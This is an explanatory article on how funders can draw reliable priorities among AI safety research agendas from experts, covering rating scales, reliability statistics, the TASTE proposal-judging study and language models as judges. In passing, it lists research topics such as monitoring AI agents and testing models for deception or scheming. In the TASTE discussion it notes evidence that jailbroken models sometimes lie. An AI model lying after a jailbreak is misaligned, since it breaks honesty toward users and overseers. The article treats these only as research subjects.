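# How to elicit reliable expert priorities among AI safety research agendas

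## What it means to rank research agendas, and to rank them reliably

AI safety research is the technical work of making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. The field divides into research agendas, which are lines of research with a shared problem and approach that a funder can support as a unit. One example is interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. No funder can fully support every agenda, so foundations, governments and AI companies ask experts which ones should get money and people first. Elicitation is a set procedure for drawing out such judgments in a form that others can compare and combine. Health agencies and environmental researchers have used it to set priorities for decades, and several groups have applied it to AI safety since 2025.

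### The funder's decision

A funder has a fixed sum to divide among agendas, so a dollar spent on one can't be spent on another. These sums have grown quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, puts AI safety giving by Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker, at about $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the figures are $60 million and $350 million. These are best guesses from public information.

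Funders in many fields could look at the returns on past funding, but in AI safety those returns mostly cannot be observed, so funders rely on expert judgment instead. Many of the harms that AI safety research aims to prevent are rare or have not happened yet, an agenda may take years to produce results, and nobody can see what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere.

Sometimes the experts are the funder's own staff. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) described 21 research areas in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical safety proposals. It starred its favourites, put a dagger on topics for which it would set a high bar, and left the rest unmarked. These three tiers help an applicant choose a topic but don't rank the areas within each tier.

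### Lists without an order

Documents that map the whole field usually don't even sort research agendas into tiers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a prominent example. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University and staff of several government AI safety institutes. A planning committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a consultation draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence, and on at least thirteen earlier frameworks and agendas. All participants received the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments, aiming for "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

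The finished text sorts technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Each area covers many topics and their open problems, but no topic has a rank or a budget share. A funder with $10 million learns that tamper-resistant hardware controls and the theory of corrigibility (how to build AI systems that accept correction and shutdown) both merit work, but not how to choose between them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, made the same point about the main overviews of the field before presenting their own ranking of 105 research areas.

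The way the contributors wrote the text probably explains the gap. When a hundred people comment on a shared draft, adding a topic harms nobody, but ranking one topic above another disadvantages some of them. A text that keeps only what nearly everyone accepts will therefore tend to list topics without ranking them. The contributors knew of alternatives, since they listed the Delphi method, a structured survey in rounds, among the techniques that AI risk assessment could borrow from other industries.

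A second meeting, in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which did more than the first to emphasize particular topics. The contributors added societal resilience as a fourth area and picked out three concerns as critical after the past year's events: misuse incidents, models whose parameters anyone can download, and AI systems that undermine oversight. For each of seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to child safety, they also named the research directions that experts judge most urgent. The document still gives no order across the areas, and a funder with a fixed sum needs one. Its conclusion describes a "high level of agreement" on priorities but also states that "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize" the objectives. Both statements can be true if the contributors agree on which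 topics belong on the list but disagree about their order.

### Three questions in one

When a funder asks which agenda should come first, the question can mean at least three things, and surveys often merge them. The first is importance, or how much solving the problem would reduce harm. The second is how much an additional dollar would achieve, which also depends on tractability (how much progress a given sum would buy) and on how much others already spend. The third is personal: respondents may think of their own careers and name the agenda they would like to work on.

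Take six agendas and a funder with $10 million. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Agenda | What researchers do | Harm avoided if solved (points) | Share solved by the next $10 million | Points bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-weight security | Keep thieves from copying a model's parameters | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Scalable oversight | Find ways to supervise AI that outperforms its supervisors | 70 | 4% | 2.8 |
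| Interpretability | Work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs | 60 | 3% | 1.8 |
| Alignment theory | Build mathematical accounts of goals and agency in AI | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Agent monitoring | Watch AI agents at work and stop harmful actions | 45 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test models for abilities such as aiding a cyberattack | 40 | 10% | 4.0 |

Model-weight security ranks first on importance and fifth on what the money buys, while evaluations rank last on importance and first on what the money buys. Both orders are valid. A government planning a ten-year programme may want the first, and a foundation with $10 million needs the second. The last column also holds only for the next $10 million. Model-weight security might need $200 million before much changes and then produce large benefits, so a full answer would give a curve for each of the six agendas,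 which a single ranking can't show.

An alignment theorist could accept every number in the table and still choose alignment theory, because their skills are most useful there. That answer is useful to a fellowship programme that matches people with projects, but it is a poor guide for the foundation.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) show how far the first two questions can diverge in practice. They held a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored possible priorities for AI security, and asked seven other experts how hard each would be to carry out. From these answers they built a cost-effectiveness score, which reflects importance, the effort required and how much others already address the problem. "Cost" here covers coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money.

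The lists of the ten most important and ten most cost-effective priorities share only two items: sharing information about incidents, and a risk-management framework for AI agents. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first for importance, and a shared hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, but neither made the other list. Some of this difference may come from the extra raters and from the formula. But the cost-effectiveness score includes importance, so the lists should overlap far more if the two questions meant nearly the same thing.

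### Five ways of asking

Once the question is fixed, there are five common ways to ask it. On a rating scale, experts score each agenda separately, for example from 1 to 5. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers. In best-worst scaling, they pick the best and worst agendas from each of several small sets. In pairwise comparison, they judge which of two agendas is better, or by how much. In a conjoint design, they choose between options that differ in several attributes, such as cost and time to results, and an analyst can estimate from their choices how much each attribute matters to them.

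Some methods require many more judgments than others. In a survey of 50 experts on 40 agendas, rating every agenda once would take 40 judgments per expert and 2,000 in total. Comparing every pair of agendas would take 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 judgments per expert and 39,000 in total. Few experts would finish 780 comparisons, so survey designers give each person a sample of the questions. How small that sample can be depends on how noisy the answers are.

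### Reliability and validity

A procedure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated with the same people, other people or other items. It is valid to the extent that the result matches what it is meant to measure, which for a funder is the actual value of funding an agenda.

Researchers measure reliability in several ways. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between the same people's answers on two occasions. It falls if an expert ranks interpretability first in March and fourth in April, with no news in between. Split-half reliability is the correlation between the rankings from two random halves of the data, such as 25 of the 50 experts and the other 25. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people's judgments of the same item match, or how close they are. It is poor if one expert rates agent monitoring 5 and a colleague rates it 2.

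Experts can disagree because they hold different but steady views, or because their own views waver. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, tested for both. They asked 605 experienced reviewers of US research grants to score summaries of mock proposals on five criteria and overall. Agreement between reviewers, on a statistic that reaches 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.61 for a summary without weaknesses and 0.26 to 0.28 for summaries with weaknesses. Two weeks later, 83 of the reviewers scored the same summaries again. Their agreement with their own earlier scores averaged 0.52 for the summary without weaknesses and 0.31 to 0.47 for the others.

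The retest groups for the flawed summaries had at most 30 people each, and the between-reviewer statistic compares the six scores within one proposal, so the exact values do not apply to a ranking of agendas. Still, some apparent disagreement between experts may be inconsistency within each of them, and surveying everyone only once cannot distinguish the two.

### How many raters a ranking needs

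The usual remedy for noisy raters is to average more of them. Suppose that each score is the sum of two things: the agenda's standing, which varies across agendas with variance T, and the rater's individual error, with variance E. The reliability of one rater is the share of the total variance that comes from the agendas, r = T / (T + E). An average over k raters keeps the same T, but if their errors are independent the error variance shrinks to E / k. The reliability of the average is then R = T / (T + E / k), which rearranges into the Spearman-Brown formula:

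R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

R is the expected correlation between this panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size from the same pool of experts. If r is 0.2, the error variance is four times the variance between agendas. R is then 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43 with three raters, 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.50 with four, and 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.80 with sixteen.

For grant proposals, 0.2 is a realistic single-rater reliability. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, gives 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 for the sciences and about 0.23 for medical research, though one study that modelled more of the review process arrived at 0.80. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites values from 0.17 to 0.37 and calculates, by the same formula, that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a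 common threshold for good reliability.

In the invented survey, if 50 experts each rated all 40 agendas, reliability would be 0.93 at r = 0.2. If each expert rated only five agendas, each agenda would get about six ratings and reliability would drop to 0.60.

r also depends on the items. When the items resemble each other, T is small and the same experts look less reliable. Schmaling and Gallo report that seven earlier studies of grant review found panel reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50, but that several of these studies covered only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%. New analyses of the full range of applications, from two sources of peer review, gave 0.61 and 0.64. A list of agendas that has already passed through a consensus process is probably similar to the narrow band. If T is half as large in the example above, r falls from 0.20 to 0.11, and the reliability of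 sixteen raters together falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

### Why a panel can be reliable and wrong

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent of one another. An error that all the raters share does not average out but becomes part of T, where it is indistinguishable from knowledge.

Suppose half of a panel ranks the six agendas in this order: evaluations, monitoring, interpretability, oversight, model-weight security, theory. The other half swaps monitoring with interpretability and security with theory. The two rankings correlate at 0.89, which most survey designers would consider high. Now suppose that model-weight security is actually the best use of the money, and that the first half has the other five in the right order. The first half's ranking then correlates with the correct ranking at 0.43, and the second half's at 0.09. This could happen if nobody on the panel works on security,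 or if the best evidence about thefts is secret. Adding a hundred more experts of the same kind would raise the correlation between the halves but leave security near the bottom.

Shared training, reading or interests can produce such an error. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations, including specifications for staged attacks on AI systems, match services that the security company Irregular sells. Three of them work at Irregular, whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research institute that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers look for bias. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly do not treat disagreement as a defect in itself, because very high agreement can be a sign that reviewers are too alike to catch each other's oversights.

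Low reliability limits validity. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a panel's averages and the real values cannot exceed the square root of R, so three raters with R = 0.43 can reach 0.65 at best. High reliability does not guarantee any minimum validity, and a panel with R = 0.93 may have a validity of zero. A second panel with a different background can sometimes expose an error that the first panel's members share. Comparing a panel's ratings with later outcomes tests validity directly. Researchers have made such comparisons in grant review, and a literature review that Hesselberg and colleagues cite found that expert scores were at best a weak predictor of later research performance.

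## How far safety researchers agree about the same proposals

Most of the reliability figures so far come from grant review in other fields. The most direct measurement for AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which set out to test whether language models can judge research proposals. The test needed proposals on which experts agree, so ten safety researchers judged the same proposals, discussed them and judged them again. A proposal describes one project of a few months, so it is much narrower than a research agenda, but experts who cannot agree on concrete projects may well struggle to agree on agendas too.

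### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote the proposals. It started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. It worked out questions that could have motivated them, such as how to find out why defences with high test scores fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues added some questions and settled on 45. The model then wrote new proposals and filtered them until three short ones remained for each question.

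The judges had between six months and four years of experience in safety research and came from MATS, a fellowship programme, and Constellation, a research centre. Four of them judged each set of three proposals. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), ranked the three with ties allowed, and stated their confidence in the set as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five sets, or six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair had about 12 minutes per set to discuss its disagreements before both members revised their answers. The partners spoke to each other directly, unlike experts in a Delphi study.

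Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking each case where a researcher scored one proposal above another and checking whether the two researchers in the other pair had the same preference. They left out ties, so two people scoring at random would agree 50% of the time. Comparing only across pairs matters because partners who have just persuaded each other would agree even if the conversation had taught them nothing.

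### What the discussion changed

Before the discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time. Afterwards, those who reported strong confidence agreed with the other pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues attribute this 15-percentage-point gain to discussion and confidence filtering together. The table separates these two factors, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
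|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Across all confidence levels, agreement fell by four points after the discussion. The gain appears only in the strong-confidence row, which holds a fifth of the comparisons. Strong-confidence judgments already agreed 59% of the time before the discussion, which accounts for six of the gain's 15 points.

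The samples are also small. Baig and colleagues chart 95% intervals, obtained by resampling the questions, but don't print the values. A rough calculation that treats every comparison as independent gives intervals of 56% to 80% for the 68% figure and 48% to 58% for the 53% figure. The rise from 59% to 68% has an interval of about −8 to +26 points, so it could easily be noise, as could the four-point fall in the bottom row. The true intervals are probably wider, because the same people and proposals recur in many comparisons.

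One researcher made 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons after discussion. That researcher's agreement with others on these was 62%, up only slightly from 59% for all their judgments before discussion. Three researchers never reported strong confidence after discussion. Agreement for the other six rose from about 52% to 75%, but the 75% is based on 28 comparisons. Baig and colleagues note that agreement rose for all seven researchers who gave strong-confidence judgments, which is encouraging, though four of the seven made four or fewer such comparisons.

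Baig and colleagues tested whether averaging two researchers' scores, without any conversation, could produce the same gain as discussion. They took the strong-confidence judgments from before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57%, against 59% without averaging, and they conclude that talking adds something that averaging does not. The test is too weak to show this. If two researchers' scores are equally noisy, averaging them should raise agreement with a third person from 59% to only about 61%, and 44 comparisons are too few to detect that difference. The test also compares different groups, since the averaged scores come from researchers who were confident before talking and the 68% comes from those who were confident afterwards. A fairer test would follow the same judgments through the discussion, whatever confidence the researchers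 reported at the end.

The best evidence for discussion comes from cases where a researcher was strongly confident and scored two proposals for the same question at least two points apart. In these cases, agreement rose from near chance before the discussion (26 comparisons) to 83% afterwards (18 comparisons). Perhaps talking helped people learn which opinions they could defend, so that strong confidence became a better sign that others would share their judgment. That would fit the table, where the gap in agreement between strong and medium confidence grows from 10 points to 26 while average agreement stays about the same. Survey designers who want to use confidence ratings should therefore collect them after the discussion, but should not expect discussion to increase agreement across the whole panel.

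### From 68% to 77%

The final set of 92 pairs has an estimated agreement of 77%. Baig and colleagues built it by keeping only judgments with strong confidence after discussion, and then only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also included pairs of proposals written for different questions, which can be compared by their overall scores.

The two-point rule raises agreement because a large gap between scores is less likely to come from a slip or a passing mood. For proposals written for the same question, it raises agreement from 68% to 83% and cuts the number of comparisons from 58 to 18. For proposals written for different questions, it raises agreement from 64% to 79% and cuts the number of comparisons from 830 to 135. The rule discards most comparisons because the researchers used little of the scale, with 72% of their 1,071 overall scores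 being a 2 or a 3.

At this stage 166 pairs remained, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them and another in 36. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. This cap makes the set more varied and, if anything, lowers agreement slightly, from around 80% to 77%. When they removed pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs were removed. Without the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remain and agreement is about 70%.

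For most pairs of proposals written for different questions, no single researcher in the opposing groups had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two, as if a funder had sent each proposal to a different reviewer. This probably understates agreement, because some reviewers are stricter than others. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

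The 77% figure is fair for clear cases but misleading as a measure of how often safety researchers agree in general. The final set keeps about 1% of the 9,045 possible pairs among the 135 proposals, and one researcher supplied 38 of its 92 preferences. The filters suit a benchmark, because its makers can drop any question without a clear answer. A funder also has to decide close cases, on which the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance.

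Similarity among the three proposals for each question doesn't seem to explain the low agreement. Pairs written for different questions should vary more in quality, yet without strong confidence after discussion, agreement on them was also between 49% and 54%. However, all the proposals had passed the same filter, and the differences in strictness add noise. Including some plainly bad proposals would probably have produced more agreement.

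### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to summarise 129 disagreements, sort them by type and assign each a main cause. The shares therefore reflect one model's interpretation of the transcripts. The last column gives an assessment of what a survey designer could do about each cause.

| Main cause | Share | What a better method could do |
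|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Ask for the expectation separately and record the spread |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Ask about each separately and let the funder set the weights |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Check understanding before scoring |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Supply a short literature summary |
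| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Edit and test the descriptions |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer its question | 5% | State the criterion |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

The bottom four named causes account for 37% of the disagreements, and none of them reflects a difference of opinion about the research. If a better method turned all of those disagreements into agreement, the agreement rate would rise by about 17 points, from 53% to 70%, since researchers disagreed in 47% of comparisons before the discussion. This estimate is generous because people who clear up a misunderstanding may still disagree for another reason. Twelve minutes of conversation should have exposed many of the misreadings, but agreement across all judgments did not rise.

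Researchers can also disagree because they give different weight to the same criteria. In one discussion, one researcher's first choice was a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple and necessary first step. The partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a proposal that drew on evidence that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After talking, the first researcher gave the two proposals equal scores but still listed their original choice first, and the partner's view did not change. Neither had made a mistake, but a single overall score hides the difference in what they valued. Separate scores for novelty and for value as a first step would show it, and the funder could then decide how much novelty should count. That would make the ranking more consistent even if the researchers still disagreed.

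Disagreement that comes from different expectations is the hardest kind to remove, and a funder may not want to remove it. If two informed people expect different results from a monitoring technique, their disagreement is a fair measure of how uncertain the result is, and it may be a reason to fund a cheap experiment to settle the question. Baig and colleagues recommend matching proposals to researchers' narrower areas of expertise, which should help where one side knows less.

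### The same problem in peer review

An agreement rate of 53% sounds far worse than the reliabilities of around 0.2 common in grant review, but the two figures are on different scales. Suppose two reviewers each score the same two proposals. Each reviewer's difference in scores is the real difference plus error, and across many such pairs of proposals the two reviewers' differences correlate at r, the reliability of one rater. If real differences and errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that both reviewers prefer the same proposal is

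P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. At r = 0 the reviewers agree half the time, and at r = 1 they always agree. At r = 0.2 they agree only 56% of the time. Across the range of reliabilities that Hesselberg and colleagues cite for grant review, agreement runs from 55% to 62%.

Under the formula, 53% agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a funder would need about 29 reviewers per proposal to reach a reliability of 0.75, compared with 12 at r = 0.2. This estimate is very imprecise. If the true agreement rate is 58%, nine reviewers would be enough, and if it is 50%, no number would be. The researchers also had only six minutes per proposal, so a grant panel with more time might agree more. On this evidence, safety researchers working alone agree about as little as grant reviewers do, or somewhat less, so a funder who asks two or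 three of them will get a ranking that depends heavily on which ones it asked.

Machine-learning conferences have a similar problem. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, had two separate committees review some of the same submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of both experiments as evidence that expert reviewers disagree substantially. Agreement can be harder to reach on decisions than on scores, because a small change in opinion can reverse the decision on a paper near the cut-off. But a committee also pools several reviewers' opinions, which should make its decisions steadier than one person's. Low agreement is thus not unique to AI safety, and a young field with few settled methods is unlikely to be an exception.

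### Language models as substitute judges

If a panel needs dozens of reviewers, using language models could save money. Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the 92 pairs of proposals and the researchers' scoring guide, and asked which proposal in each pair the researcher had scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 41% of the time. Each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

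Even Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models guessed independently at random on 92 pairs, the best of them would score about 60% on average. The evidence for Fable 5 is somewhat stronger than that because its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it improved in the same way when it scored proposals one at a time. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a few weeks later and are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored only 51% and 48%. So strength at other tasks doesn't guarantee skill at predicting these researchers' preferences.

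The comparison with 77% for humans also favors the humans, because Baig and colleagues selected the pairs using preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion. On the unfiltered judgments, humans were themselves near chance. Without the four most frequent proposals, the human figure falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, which cuts the gap from 17 points to eight. A gap probably remains, but its size depends a good deal on which pairs are in the test.

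The scoring guide told judges to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often didn't, which explains some of their errors. When shown the question, Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs written for different questions but only 31% of pairs written for the same one. Hiding the question improved five leading models' scores on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Some models also changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places, with their stated probabilities moving by as much as 25 points. This is a reason to run each comparison in both orders when using a model as a judge.

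Examples of the researchers' earlier scores helped some models. Kimi K3 reached 66% with examples and the scoring guide, up from 59% with the guide alone. But models given examples often based their written reasons on which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A model could become good at this and still judge research poorly, because it would be copying one person's habits, including the mistaken ones.

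A model can also match human scores on average but rank proposals differently. Chen and colleagues had human reviewers and several models judge 70 one-page proposals by student teams. GPT-4.1, by now an old model, came closest to the human scores but often differed from them on which proposals were best. It also gave higher scores to proposals that students had developed with AI help, while the human reviewers saw no real advantage in those proposals. A funder who checked only the average scores would miss both problems, and the second could distort a funding round if some applicants use AI more than others.

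All these tests treat human preference as the correct answer. An earlier project, *TastyBench* (2025), instead used how quickly papers gather citations, and found that the models of the time predicted this poorly. The team suspected that citations were a flawed measure of a project's worth.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, judged proposals by experimental results. They set eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A human expert or a language model proposed experiments, and a separate model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each run had 40 hours of computing time on one specialised chip, and the final solution was scored on data the proposer had never seen. The 24 human experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human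 attempt at each problem as the standard.

In this setting, a model made better research decisions than experts did. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human run.

That makes it harder to interpret a low TASTE score as a general lack of research judgment. A model could disagree with the ten researchers because its judgment is worse than theirs, or because their preferences don't reliably predict which research would succeed. TasteVal can't be used to tell which explanation is right, since its proposers received a fixed problem with a measurable goal and learned from each result within hours. Someone choosing between interpretability and model-weight security gets no such feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not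 test the choice of which problems are worth solving. For now, a funder could reasonably use a model to check proposals for misreadings or missing literature, which account for about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE, but has little basis for counting the model's preference as another expert's vote.

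## Rating each agenda on a scale

The simplest way to learn what experts think of whole agendas is to ask them to score each one. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues did this for 105 research areas in a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They report the mean scores and the number of raters for every area they ranked, so readers can work out how much the ranking depends on individual answers.

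### From a list to a score

The survey team took much of their first list of research areas from a 2024 review of open problems in language-model safety. They kept only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, such as hardware and monitoring tools, and left out governance. About 15 experts suggested additions, removals and rewordings, and a small pilot group tested the questions. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories.

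How a list divides the field affects the ranking. The list had separate areas for testing a model's cyber abilities, its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and its capacity to deceive, and all three finished in the top five. Combined, they would have taken one place. Respondents also suggested 16 directions missing from the list, which therefore could not receive scores.

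Each respondent chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, read a short description of each area and said how far they agreed with two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
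- **Tractability:** an additional investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

The five answers ran from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Respondents could also answer "I don't know" or skip an area. A "neutral" answer counts as a 3 in the mean, while "I don't know" is excluded. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens, 2016) analyses a newborn health survey that made the same distinction. Experts entered 0.5 if they were informed but undecided and left a blank if they knew too little to judge.

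O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability, one of several ways to combine the two, and called the result its "promise", with a maximum of 25. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part. The respondents supplied 546 assessments, about ten per person and 5.2 per area, out of the 5,565 possible if everyone had rated every area.

### What a 5 means

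Respondents rated how strongly they agreed, not how large a benefit they expected. Someone who is sure that an area would cut the risk by a tenth and someone who thinks it would cut the risk in half can both "strongly agree". A mean of 5 instead of 4 may therefore reflect more confidence rather than a larger expected benefit. The harm threshold also hides differences in scale, because an area that could prevent an accident with 200 deaths and one that could prevent a catastrophe with millions of deaths both address "severe harm". O'Brien and colleagues chose concrete thresholds so that experts from different backgrounds could answer, and they compare these thresholds to the numerical safety goals in nuclear regulation.

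In the AI security workshop, Gekker and colleagues used a 1–5 scale that was closer to a measure of the size of a project's benefit. They described each score to participants and later converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions. A 5 then counts ten times as much as a 4, and a 1 counts against a project. If ten experts all answer 4, the converted mean is 10. If three of them switch to 5, it rises to 37, although the mean on the original scale only rises from 4.0 to 4.3. The conversion makes large benefits visible, but it also gives a few enthusiasts a lot of influence.

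The tractability statement probably favored some kinds of research. Evaluations can produce measurable results within months, while theoretical work often takes longer and is harder to measure. O'Brien and colleagues classify nine of the top 15 areas as evaluation, detection or monitoring, and theories of how deep learning works ranked last. They acknowledge that the two-year horizon puts slow research at a disadvantage.

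### The results

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | CBRN evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Automated tools for monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
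| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Importance ratings did little to narrow the list. Of the 76 areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked, 40 had a mean importance rating of at least 4 ("agree"), but only 15 of those also reached 4 on tractability.

Several of the others scored high on importance but much lower on tractability. Access control for model weights had the widest gap, with 4.75 on importance and 2.75 on tractability. Secure supply chains scored 4.57 and 3.00, and protecting model weights through encryption and key management scored 4.50 and 3.25. The survey's summary lists eight such areas, all in security engineering or the deeper understanding of models. The detailed table has a ninth, iterated distillation and amplification, which belongs to neither group and is a proposal to train stronger AI systems with help from weaker ones.

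O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes over two to five years for the security areas. This is reasonable, but the ratings only partly support it, because nobody asked respondents what a larger budget would achieve.

The list of the 15 most promising areas breaks its stated rule that every area must average at least 4 on both statements. Two listed areas fall short on tractability: safety in multi-agent interactions (11th) averages 3.86, and the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models (12th) averages 3.50. The list also omits two areas that meet the rule: transparency and communication between AI agents (16th) and the alignment of AI with several value systems at once (19th). Exactly 15 areas meet the rule, so the survey team probably printed the first 15 rows of the full ranking instead of the filtered list. As a result, the area on reasoning appears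 both among the most promising areas and among those that are important but hard to advance.

The other 29 areas have no rank because two or fewer people rated their importance or their tractability, so a missing rank doesn't indicate a low opinion of the area. Five categories have no ranked areas: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. Evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research also have no rank, although the other three evaluation areas finished second, third and fifth. With one or two more raters, this fourth area might also have ranked near the top.

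### How much depends on one answer

The top-ranked area has a perfect importance score because all three of its raters strongly agreed. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, its mean importance would have been 13/3 = 4.33 and its promise score 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.42, and it would have ranked sixth. It would have ranked third with an answer of 4 and 23rd with an answer of 1.

A missing rating can matter as much. Four people rated this area's tractability, so at least one of them did not rate its importance. If that person had given it a 3, the area would have scored 19.13 and tied for fourth with cyber evaluations.

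More raters make a score much steadier. Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities came sixth, with a score of 18.59 from 16 raters. If one of those raters had lowered their importance rating by two points, the score would have dropped by 0.53 to 18.06, and the area would have tied for eighth. The same change would have lowered the first-placed area's score by 2.83 points.

Averages of only a few ratings are also more likely to be extreme by chance. Eight areas have only three importance ratings each, and they rank 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th out of 76. The five areas with 14 or more ratings all rank between 6th and 25th. Chance is only part of the explanation. Four of the eight areas make up the deep-learning theory category, which experts may well consider marginal to safety. But the same three people could have rated all four, in which case one harsh rater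 would have lowered the whole category's ranking.

A rough calculation shows that the 2025 survey can separate the top of its list from the bottom but can't put the top 15 areas in order. Gekker and colleagues found that the standard deviation of their experts' 1–5 importance ratings averaged 0.89 per project. If the figure is 0.9 for both statements in the 2025 survey, each mean of four ratings has a standard error of 0.45. For an area near the top, the promise score then has a standard error of about 2.8, assuming errors in the two means are independent, and the difference between two such areas has a standard error of about 3.9. First and 15th place are only 4.25 points apart, hardly more than one standard error, while the top 15 and the bottom 15 are at least 6.9 points apart, or about two standard errors. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "directional".

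The newborn-health survey, in which 91 experts answered five questions about each of 205 research ideas, suggests how many raters a stable ranking would need. Yoshida and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of these experts at each sample size and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's. Samples of 15 experts typically recovered 12 of the 20, and samples of 55 recovered 15, while chance alone would recover about two. The ranking of all 205 ideas stabilized with fewer experts, and samples of 45 typically had a correlation of 0.95 with the full group's ranking. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each sample was drawn from the group it was compared with. Most areas in the AI safety survey had fewer than ten raters, well below the smallest sample that Yoshida and colleagues tested.

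Confidence intervals would have made the uncertainty easier to see. *Ideometrics*, an overview of methods for ranking ideas, describes how to compute them by resampling the experts' answers. But this fails for the area in first place, because all three of its answers were 5. Every resample would have a mean of 5.00, so the interval would have no width and the least certain score would look like the most certain. An analyst would have to estimate the spread from areas with more raters, as in the rough calculation above.

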